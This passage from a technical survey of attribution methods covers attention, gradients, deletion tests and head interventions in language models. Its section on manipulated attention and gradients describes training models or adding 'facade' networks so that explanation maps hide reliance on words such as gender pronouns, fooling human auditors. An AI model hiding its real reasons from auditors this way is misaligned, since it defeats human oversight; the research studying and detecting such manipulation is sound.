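| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

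On film reviews, the attribution methods largely agreed with each other about the BiLSTM but not with attention, as Jain and Wallace had found. This pattern did not hold for DistilBERT. There, integrated gradients agreed slightly better with attention rollout than with LIME, so if agreement were the standard, one would have to reject LIME before rollout. The τ between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP was only 0.11, even though both approximate the same quantity. The highest correlations for DistilBERT, about 0.4 to 0.6, were between methods that share most of their calculation.

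A low Kendall's τ shows that two rankings differ, but not which one is wrong. Both may be wrong, or both may be correct but measure different effects, such as those of zeroing an attention weight and masking a token. High agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are correct, because two methods can share an error. Before interpreting a correlation, researchers have to show that at least one ranking predicts the effect that matters, such as the change in the model's answer when a word is removed.

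Neely and colleagues also found that τ can be close to 0 for maps that look alike. On one review sentence, most of the methods highlighted "technically", yet their average τ was 0.01. They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention and instead have people check whether explanations match intuition for the task at hand. The results support the first recommendation well. The second would replace a weak test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, which someone trying to hide a model's reasons could pass.

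### Manipulated attention and manipulated gradients

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. If m_t is 1 for each word to hide and 0 for the others, their method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − Σ_t a_t m_t)

The penalty is 0 when the hidden words receive no attention, and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. The model computes the resulting weights itself, unlike the alternative weights in Jain and Wallace's search.

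They tested this on an averaging model, a BiLSTM and BERT. One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, in data where most surgeons were men. Another was to identify a person's gender from a biography, where the pronouns decided the label. For the third, they added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review, so that only the review revealed the sentiment. They changed BERT so that the hidden words and the other words could not exchange information before reaching [CLS], and penalised the head that gave the hidden words the most attention. These are some of the results with λ = 0.1:

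| Task and model | Attention on hidden words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Gender, averaging model | 99.2% → 3.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 66.8% |
| Gender, BERT | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment, averaging model | 48.4% → 36.4% | 70.7% → 67.9% | 48.9% |
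| Sentiment, BERT | 96.2% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |

Every model except the sentiment averaging model kept almost all of its accuracy, far more than it could have without the hidden words. Pruthi and colleagues traced how the two simpler models did this. The averaging model made the vectors for the hidden words longer, which offset their small weights. A ⊙ G depends on a vector's length as well as its weight, so multiplying by the gradient would reveal that the model still used these words. The BiLSTM instead passed the information to neighbouring hidden states. When the researchers set its weights on the pronouns to 0, it still classified over 99% of the gender examples correctly. A ⊙ G would not reveal the BiLSTM's use of the pronouns, because it would credit the neighbouring positions.

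Three graduate students then looked at heat maps from the BiLSTM that predicted occupations. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. For how well the maps captured what drives the predictions, they rated the original maps 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated maps 2.67. Maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary, which often put all the attention on one uninformative word, scored 1.00. Three people are too few to estimate how often others would be fooled, but their near-perfect agreement shows that the deception can work.

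Gradients can be manipulated too. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a BERT classifier with a small second transformer, called a facade. They trained the facade to give every class nearly the same score while having large gradients at irrelevant words, then merged the two networks by adding their outputs. The facade can do both because a function can have a steep slope while its value stays within a narrow range. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of 0, but its slope reaches 10.

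In one version, the facade concentrated the gradient on the first word of the text. On film review sentences, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. The first word had the largest gradient times input in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and 99.5% after it. On a task similar to one used by Pruthi and colleagues, in which the model tells physicians from surgeons, the share rose from 5.8% to 97.4%. A gradient map could therefore hide a reliance on gender, as a manipulated attention map could.

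The facade affected integrated gradients less. The first word ranked highest in 2.2% of review sentences before the facade was added and 2.8% after. The facade's output is nearly the same for the baseline and the text, so its large gradients mostly cancel along the path between them. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest in 47.8% of sentences even with integrated gradients.

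They manipulated gradients at the input, not G or R. If the target is a logit, the facade leaves both unchanged in the original model's heads, because the two networks run side by side and only their outputs are added. But the facade also has its own heads, and these might come out on top if someone ranked all the heads by the size of R, even though removing them would hardly change the predictions.

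Both papers assume a developer who sets out to deceive, and neither measures how often ordinary training produces such misleading maps. The numbers on the maps are correct, since the model does use the manipulated attention weights to mix its hidden states, and the manipulated gradients are true derivatives of its output. But an auditor who treats either map as a list of the words the model relied on will be wrong.

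## Removing tokens to test an explanation

Deleting words can expose a manipulated heat map. If a classifier relies on pronouns but its map highlights other words, deleting the highlighted words will hardly change its answer, but deleting the pronouns will change it. The deletion test works this way for any attribution method, and unlike a rank correlation, it doesn't need a second method to compare against.

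### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The test ranks a text's tokens by their attributions, removes the highest-ranked ones and runs the model again. Let f(x) be the probability the model gives to its original answer for the text x. Let x_k be the text with only the top k% of tokens, and x∖x_k the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = average over k of f(x) − f(x∖x_k)

sufficiency = average over k of f(x) − f(x_k)

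*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over k = 5, 10, 20 and 50. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

A deletion curve plots f as more tokens are removed, and the area under it is its average height. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked tokens first, so a larger area is better.

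For example, suppose a model gives the text "superb moving film today" a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and only "superb" and "moving" affect that probability. It is 0.72 with "superb" but not "moving", 0.70 with "moving" but not "superb", and 0.40 with neither. The table compares two rankings of the tokens, averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top one and the top two tokens.

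| Ranking | f after removing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 tokens | Area | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, film, today | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| film, superb, moving, today | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

All three measures prefer the first ranking, though they needn't agree in general.

### Zeroing attention weights in order

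Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a deletion test inside the model. They set attention weights to 0 one after another, starting at the top of a ranking, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, until the predicted class changed. A ranking that needs fewer removals is better at identifying what the decision depended on. This test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because the weights only have to identify the important vectors entering the attention layer, not the important words in the text.

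Finding the smallest set of tokens whose removal changes a model's prediction would require trying every subset, so "Is Attention Interpretable?" compared four rankings for removing tokens: random order, the attention weights A, the gradients G of the predicted class's probability with respect to those weights, and the elementwise product A ⊙ G. The paper tested 24 models that classified questions by topic or reviews by rating. Sixteen had a recurrent or convolutional encoder, which mixes information between positions before the attention layer, and the other eight had no encoder.

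Removing only the largest attention weight rarely changed a model's decision. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, it did so in 9 to 14% of texts. Serrano and Smith also removed weights in the order given by each ranking and plotted the fraction they had to remove to change the decision. Ranking by attention often required fewer removals than random order, but ranking by gradient usually required fewer than ranking by attention. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these sixteen models, the gradient ranking required fewer removals for more than half of all test texts. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often required slightly fewer still.

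None of the rankings gave a concise explanation. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their predicted class until nearly every weight was removed, even in models that attend to hundreds of words.

The product of attention and gradient, A ⊙ G, most clearly outperforms the gradient alone, G, at the first removal. In all 24 models, removing the top item by A ⊙ G changed the decision more often than removing the top item by attention. In 14 of them, removing the top item by G changed it less often than removing the top item by attention, because an item can have a steep gradient but a weight so small that removing it makes little difference.

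Serrano and Smith did not rank tokens by R_ij / (1 − a_ij), which would have been better for this experiment. Zeroing a weight and rescaling the others is the same as masking the token. These classifiers have only a linear layer between attention and the logits, so when the target is a logit, this score is the exact drop in that logit from removing each token alone.

Decisions changed after fewer removals with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, than with recurrent ones, and after far fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, though their product was still often best. In one such model, trained on Amazon reviews, between 0.5% and 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their weights removed, depending on the ranking. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions. The large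 number of removals needed with these encoders may therefore reflect redundancy in the hidden states as much as poor rankings.

### Whether a token helped or hurt

Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them can't show that a word counted against the answer. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive with a probability of 0.7 and gives "horrible" most of its attention. If removing that word raises the probability to 0.9, the word counted against the answer, but a reader who took the map as a list of reasons for the answer would think it counted in favor.

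Liu and colleagues built a test for this error. They take the token with the largest attribution in absolute value, replace it, and record the drop in the model's confidence. A violation occurs when the attribution and the drop have opposite signs. They tested nine methods on six tasks. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, while the other models were mostly recurrent and convolutional text classifiers. Chefer and colleagues proposed the last two methods in the table, where P is the relevance of each attention weight.

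| Method | Violations, other models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers | Sufficiency, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Attention times value length | 0.244 | 0.423 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Input times gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.090 | 0.159 |
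| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| A ⊙ G | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| G ⊙ P across layers | – | 0.265 | 0.194 | 0.123 |
| A ⊙ G across layers | – | 0.212 | 0.318 | 0.093 |

In the transformers, attention got the sign wrong almost as often as random scores did. Input times gradient did no better, so a method can produce negative scores and still assign them to the wrong tokens. Combining attention with its gradients worked best. But A ⊙ G from the final layer alone scored slightly below raw attention on comprehensiveness, even though it got the sign wrong far less often.

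Liu and colleagues attribute the success of A ⊙ G largely to its ability to show whether a token helped or hurt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two best methods for transformers discard negative products and so give only positive scores. In these methods, the gradients keep harmful tokens from ranking near the top but don't identify them as harmful.

An experiment that splits the gradient into its sign and its size points the same way. The numbers are violation rates:

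| Signal | Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | News (AG News) | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| A ⊙ sign of G | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| A ⊙ absolute value of G | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| A ⊙ G | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Multiplying by the absolute value adds no information about direction, but it reduced violations at least as much as multiplying by the sign did. This is probably because it moves tokens with little effect down the ranking. When removing a token barely changes the output, the direction of the change is close to chance, so any method that ranks such tokens first will often fail the test. The full product did much better than either part, which supports the claim that the sign matters too.

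### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model becomes less confident, the cause may be the loss of important words or the unfamiliarity of the damaged text. One response is to retrain the model on the damaged inputs. Hooker and colleagues did this for images and found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use evidence that the original did not.

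Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results. They deleted the token, set the attention on it to 0, or replaced it with a mask marker (a vector of zeros for an image region). Averaging reduces the influence of any one method, but it also hides how much their results differ.

In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured that disagreement in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their model was a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. They deleted image patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the image, or masking them in the attention layers so that the model never received them. The black and white values were outside the range of the test scans.

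The methods included Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their average gradients, and HiResCAM, which multiplies activations and gradients entry by entry. Gradient rollout multiplies gradient-weighted attention across layers. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
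| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches as the replacement, the four methods were almost indistinguishable from random deletion, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were. With attention masking, all four methods were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the order of the methods depends on the replacement, but only gradient rollout and Grad-CAM traded the lead, and their confidence intervals overlap. The stronger finding is that a poor replacement can hide nearly all the difference between a useful explanation and a random one.

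One reason to prefer attention masking is that it removes a patch instead of replacing it with a strange one. It suits transformers because they can process any number of patches, though a model may still produce odd outputs when most of an image's patches are missing.

Their other comparison concerns what each method knows about the answer, because only the gradient methods explain one class in particular. To put all the methods on an equal footing, Poolpol and colleagues also calculated the gradient methods for all three classes, using absolute gradients, and averaged the maps. The results with attention masking were:

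| Method | Deletion area, one class | Deletion area, classes averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |

Gradient rollout no longer outperformed plain attention when it was not computed for a particular class. This suggests that gradients helped mainly by supplying information about the class. Grad-CAM did much worse than attention, but that comparison is less informative because averaging absolute gradients changes how the method works as well as the information it uses.

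These objections have led some researchers to abandon deletion. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, argues that removing words produces unfamiliar inputs and that a model can still reach the same answer through redundant routes after an important word is removed. He therefore trains a small network to predict, from BERT's attention weights, which words people would mark as reasons. The network matched human choices better than 13 other methods on three tasks. This comparison tests whether its explanations are plausible to people, but not whether they are faithful to how BERT reached its answers.

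### Keeping the same amount of text

Some newer tests remove tokens at random instead of cutting off the ranking at a fixed point. Zhao and Shan proposed a version in 2024 that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled between 0 and 1, and replaces each removed token with a vector of zeros. The test then measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change.

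Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this procedure favors methods that give high scores to everything, because they keep more of the text and the output stays closer to the original. On film reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores reached 0.132 on the sufficiency measure (higher is better in this version), compared with 0.052 for attention. Random scores also beat all four gradient methods tested.

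Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average survival probability equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Raising them to the power α = 1/2 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Two methods compared at the same π then keep the same expected number of tokens. The test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

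In January 2026, the paper that introduced Grad-ELLM applied the token-removal test to language models that generate text from left to right, using two sets of film reviews, the BoolQ set of yes-or-no questions, and two text-generation tasks. It compared attention from the last layer with several gradient methods, including saliency, which uses only the size of the gradient, and with Value Zeroing, which sets a token's vector to 0 and measures the effect directly. Grad-ELLM is a variant of gradient-weighted attention that multiplies the positive part of a token's weight gradient by its attention score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

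| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
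| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |

No family of methods is consistently best on sufficiency. In the two smaller models, all the methods in the table beat random scores, but they differ from each other by less than 0.02. In the 70-billion-parameter model, attention ranks first.

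Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in all three models, but this is weaker evidence for combining attention with gradients than it looks. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM used based on its results on each dataset, an advantage the other methods didn't have. For Llama 8B, the average also depends heavily on BoolQ, where scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with at most 0.81 on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention lead with averages of 0.57, Grad-ELLM has 0.55 and random scores have 0.50, so attention ranks below random in the table only because of BoolQ.

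Attention does much better here than in the sign test, partly because these scores measure how far the output moves, regardless of direction. A token that weighed against the answer therefore counts as much as one that supported it, so confusing the two doesn't lower attention's score.

Removing a token can also change where the model attends. Huang and Chan ran a second version of the test that kept the attention weights from the original text, so only the content of the removed tokens could change the output. Input times gradient and DeepLIFT then scored better than attention on both measures for Llama 8B, with sufficiency scores of 0.582 and 0.584 against 0.569. Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness. The ranking depends on whether the rest of the attention can adjust, as with zeroing a weight and masking a token.

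Huang and Chan acknowledge that controlling the amount of text doesn't make the remaining text natural. A vector of zeros is still an unusual input. On single review sentences with Llama 8B, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when about half to two-thirds of the text remained. The methods may rank the top words poorly, or the model may need ordinary context before any word is useful.

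### Faithfulness scores that can't separate methods

A deletion score can also be too noisy to rank anything. In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on 1,000 images in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, using a convolutional network and seven newer image models, most of them variants of the vision transformer. One of their measures was faithfulness correlation, which they computed by altering random sets of pixels and checking whether the sets with higher total attribution caused larger changes in the output.

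The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A statistical test showed no consistent difference between the 11 methods that work with every model (p = 0.57). A second measure, which removes pixels in steps, showed some sign of a difference, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

The settings explain much of this. Each altered set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and there were only 20 sets per image. A correlation calculated from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers typically differs from 0 by about 0.23, which is nearly the same as the spread Nishankar and colleagues observed between images. They also took the absolute value of every attribution before testing, so methods that distinguish helpful pixels from harmful ones lost that information. They rightly limit their conclusion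 to these settings.

The benchmark ran attention rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, because the other models lack the kind of attention these methods need. On the stepwise measure, rollout scored lowest of all 13 methods, at −0.120. AttnLRP scored −0.025 and integrated gradients 0.016. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, scored best, at 0.089. Yet rollout's maps were the most stable under small changes to the image, so a stable explanation can still be a poor guide to what the model used. The benchmark did not include a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

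Rankings also changed from one model to another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. This tests whether a map locates the object, not whether it is faithful to the model. Across pairs of models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box for 98% of images with the convolutional network but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. A random pixel would have fallen inside the box about 60% of the time.

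## Intervening on attention heads

Researchers study attention heads by switching them off, changing their weights or forcing them to attend to a chosen word. Deleting words from a text can show which words a model needed, but not which heads it used.

### Restoring heads in ranked order

Katz and Wolf tested whether the heads with the largest R are the important ones. They set the outputs of all attention heads to zero, switched the heads back on in ranked order, and plotted the model's accuracy against the share of heads restored. The score is the area under this curve, which is the average accuracy as the heads are restored. It is high when the top-ranked heads are enough for the model to answer correctly.

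The 21 tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital, an athlete's sport or a word's antonym. In 15 of them, the prompt never states the task, so the model has to infer it from solved examples. The other six use ordinary sentences. For each task, Katz and Wolf computed R on 25 examples with the correct answer as the target, ranked the heads by the average norm of R, and tested the ranking on other examples. They did this for GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B.

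Their main comparison was causal mediation, which here means zeroing one head at a time in the intact model and measuring the effect on the answer. For GPT-2 XL this takes 1,200 forward passes per example, while R takes one forward and one backward pass. They also ranked the heads by the norm of A, at random, and by layer. These are some of the scores for GPT-2 XL:

| Task (solved examples in the prompt) | Random | Last layer first | Largest A first | Smallest A first | Causal mediation | Largest R first |
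|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport (5) | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Country's capital (5) | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Antonym (5) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Antonym (1) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Capitalise a word (5) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Capitalise a word (1) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

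When the prompt had five or ten solved examples, R gave the best ranking on most tasks. Causal mediation usually did best when the prompt had one example or none and the model often failed. On questions written as ordinary sentences without solved examples, R did better only where the model was accurate.

One result from Llama 2 7B suggests why. On capitalisation without examples, the model's accuracy was 0.4 with all heads, but restoring heads in the order given by causal mediation produced an average accuracy of 0.52, so the model must have done better with some heads switched off. Causal mediation can put harmful heads last because it measures whether removing a head helps or hurts. The norm of R has no sign, so a harmful head with a large R is restored early.

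Restoring heads in the last layers first uses no information about the task, yet this order scored 0.34 on the athletes' sports, the same as causal mediation, and beat R on capitalisation with one example. A late head can copy content from a word straight to the final position, while an early head often needs later heads to pass its content on. Part of a ranking's score may therefore come from favouring late layers. R scored 0.44 on the athletes' sports, however, which shows that it contains more than the depth of each head.

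The results of causal mediation also depend on how the experimenter removes a head. Katz and Wolf tried replacing each head's output with its average over other examples instead of with zero. On the athletes' sports task with five examples, the resulting ranking of heads scored 0.16 and the reversed ranking scored 0.18, both lower than a random ordering.

### Why the norm of A is a weak baseline

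Ranking heads by the norm of A scored 0.09 on the athletes' sports, less than half the score of a random order. Reversing the ranking raised the score to 0.24. An uninformative measure would score about the same in both directions, so the norm of A contains information, but large values tend to belong to heads that help little.

The softmax explains much of this, because it makes the norm of A measure how concentrated the attention is rather than what the head contributes. In a 16-token prompt, a head that puts all its attention on the first token has a norm of 4, while one that spreads it evenly over the available tokens has a norm of about 1.84. If idle heads attend to the first token, as Katz and Wolf suggest, ranking by the norm of A restores them first.

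In Llama 2 7B, the reversed order sometimes beat R. On questions about capitals without solved examples, it scored 0.58 and R scored 0.43. The comparison therefore shows that R is better than one poor summary of A, but it doesn't show that attention weights contain little information about which heads matter. The length of the weighted value vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues used, would be a fairer baseline because a sink with a short value vector would score low.

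### What the norm of R leaves out

Researchers were ranking heads by their gradients before anyone studied R as an attention matrix. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig used gradients to choose which heads to prune from trained transformers. They multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which equals 1 in the ordinary model, and ranked heads by the average size of the loss's derivative with respect to ξ. This estimates how much the loss would change if the head were gone. For one head,

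∂F/∂ξ = Σ_i g_i · o_i = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij G_ij

The result is the sum of all the entries of A ⊙ G. Row i contributes g_i · o_i, which is also the row average that the backward pass subtracts when it computes R.

If a head gives one token a weight of 1 and that token has a weight gradient of 2, every entry in its row of R is 0, because a small change in the scores would not move any attention. Zeroing the head would still lower the target by 2, and the derivative with respect to ξ is 2, but ranking by R would put this head last. Conversely, R can be large while g_i · o_i is 0 if the head's output has no net effect but shifting its attention would change the target.

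The derivative with respect to ξ is therefore the appropriate measure for pruning, while R is suited to questions about where a head should attend. Katz and Wolf did not include the older measure in their test. They acknowledge that other methods, particularly gradient-based ones, might match or outperform R, and say they were not trying to find a new way to locate components.

### Adding R to the attention weights

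Katz and Wolf also used R to change a model's answers without training it, a method they call attention patching. They computed R for 25 examples with known answers, averaged the maps for each head, multiplied the averages by −30 and added them to the attention weights on new prompts. The factor is negative because their target is a loss. For comparison, they added the unscaled average of A instead.

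The algebra predicts that this should help, at least on the prompt that produced R. If the target is a logit, adding R to the weights in row i changes the target to first order by

Σ_j R_ij G_ij = Σ_j a_ij (G_ij − Σ_k a_ik G_ik)²

This is the attention-weighted variance of the weight gradients in the row, so it is never negative. With the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and weight gradients (2, 2, −1) from the earlier example, R is (0.30, 0.18, −0.48). Adding R to the weights gives (0.80, 0.48, −0.28), which raises the logit from 1.4 to 2.84. The new weights still sum to 1 because a row of R sums to 0, but one of them is negative, which a softmax cannot produce. Adding the map can lower the logit if the map is an average over other prompts or if the step is large.

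The table gives accuracy before and after patching:

| Task (solved examples in the prompt) | GPT-2 XL | With A added | With R added | OPT-1.3B | With A added | With R added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word (0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Pick the middle of three words (0) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Next item in a series (0) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
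| Antonym (0) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Antonym (1) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Pick the middle of three words (10) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

On capitalisation, the patch brought GPT-2 XL with no solved examples close to the 0.99 it reached with ten. The patch helped far less with antonyms, and not at all with naming the country of a landmark, where both models stayed at 0.00. The averaging probably explains the difference. An averaged map can direct heads to the right positions, but it contains almost nothing about the words in a new prompt. To capitalise a word or pick the middle one of three, the model mainly has to copy from the right position, whereas to give an antonym it has to draw on what it learned in training.

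Adding A is a weak control for this experiment because it makes each row sum to 2, unless the software rescales the rows afterwards, which Katz and Wolf do not mention. Rows that sum to 2 roughly double what every head writes to the residual stream, which could explain why accuracy on the middle word fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Adding a random map whose rows sum to 0 would test more directly whether the pattern in R matters.

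Katz and Wolf call both experiments a proof of concept on simple tasks. Patching requires prompts of the same length and format, and ordinary gradient descent does better. They used the same factor of −30 for every task and model, so tuning it might improve the results. They conclude that R reflects the model's "desired attention", but R depends on the loss, and the 25 correct answers determine its direction. The experiment shows that these corrections work on new prompts, but it doesn't show that the model was already using those connections.

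### Forcing heads to attend to a cue

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) investigates which heads would improve a translation if they attended more to a particular word. For example, the German translation of "it" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, so a model has to find that noun, often in an earlier sentence. The main test set, ContraPro, has 12,000 such cases, each with three translations that differ in one word. The model is right if it gives the correct translation the highest probability.

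To raise a head's attention to a cue, the researchers replace the cue's score. If the cue consists of m tokens and should receive a total weight of C, each of them gets the score

s̃_ij = log( C / (m(1 − C)) · Σ_k exp(s_ik) )

where the sum covers the other tokens in the row. These tokens keep their scores, so their weights shrink in proportion. If their exponentials add up to 10, a single cue needs a score of log 990, or about 6.9, to receive 99% of the attention.

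Testing every head this way is expensive. EuroLLM 1.7B, a language model for European languages, has 384 heads, and the study covered ten relations between tokens, such as from a pronoun to its noun. This makes 3,840 combinations, each of which requires a run through the whole test set. Maka and colleagues therefore use the weight gradient G to choose which combinations to test. For each example, they take the largest value of −∂L/∂a_ij among the token pairs in the relation, then average over the dataset. The loss that worked best was

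L = max(0, p_wrong − p_correct)

where p_wrong is the highest probability among the wrong words.

They judged each loss by average precision, which measures how near the top of the ranking the helpful combinations are. A perfect ranking scores 1. A combination counted as helpful if forcing the attention to 0.99 raised accuracy above the 99% confidence interval for the unmodified model's accuracy.

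| Loss | EuroLLM 1.7B | EuroLLM 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p_correct | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| log p_wrong − log p_correct | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.544 | 0.314 |
| p_wrong − p_correct | 0.423 | 0.370 | 0.513 | 0.376 |
| max(0, p_wrong − p_correct) | 0.536 | 0.561 | 0.584 | 0.451 |

Average precision on EuroLLM 1.7B was only 0.005 with the ordinary log-likelihood loss, but rose to 0.444 when the loss for the wrong word was subtracted. A head can lower the ordinary loss by making every German pronoun more likely, which doesn't help the model choose between them. The ordinary loss did much better on one other task, where Qwen had to supply a verb that English leaves out, but its score of 0.356 was still below the 0.483 for the best loss in the table.

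After ranking the combinations, Maka and colleagues forced the attention only in the top 3%. For EuroLLM 9B on ContraPro, this takes 175 GPU hours instead of 5,824. Because the method cut GPU time by more than 96%, they could study 50 combinations of model, language pair and type of ambiguity.

The gradient is good at finding the heads that help most, but not at predicting the effect on every head. On ContraPro with EuroLLM 1.7B, the rank correlation between gradient and change in accuracy was 0.53 among the combinations that improved accuracy, compared with −0.14 for the attention weight. Over all combinations, it was 0.17 for the gradient and 0.18 for the attention weight. Maka and colleagues point out that forcing attention towards a cue also takes it away from other tokens that the head may need.

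G does not include this loss of attention elsewhere, but the correction that AtP* makes for a patched key does. For a cue whose weight rises from a_ij to C, it estimates the change in the target as

(C − a_ij)(G_ij − M_ij)

where M_ij is again the average weight gradient of the other tokens. A cue with a weight gradient of 2 would therefore do harm if the other tokens averaged 3. Maka and colleagues did not test this estimate, so whether it would predict the harmful cases better is an open question.

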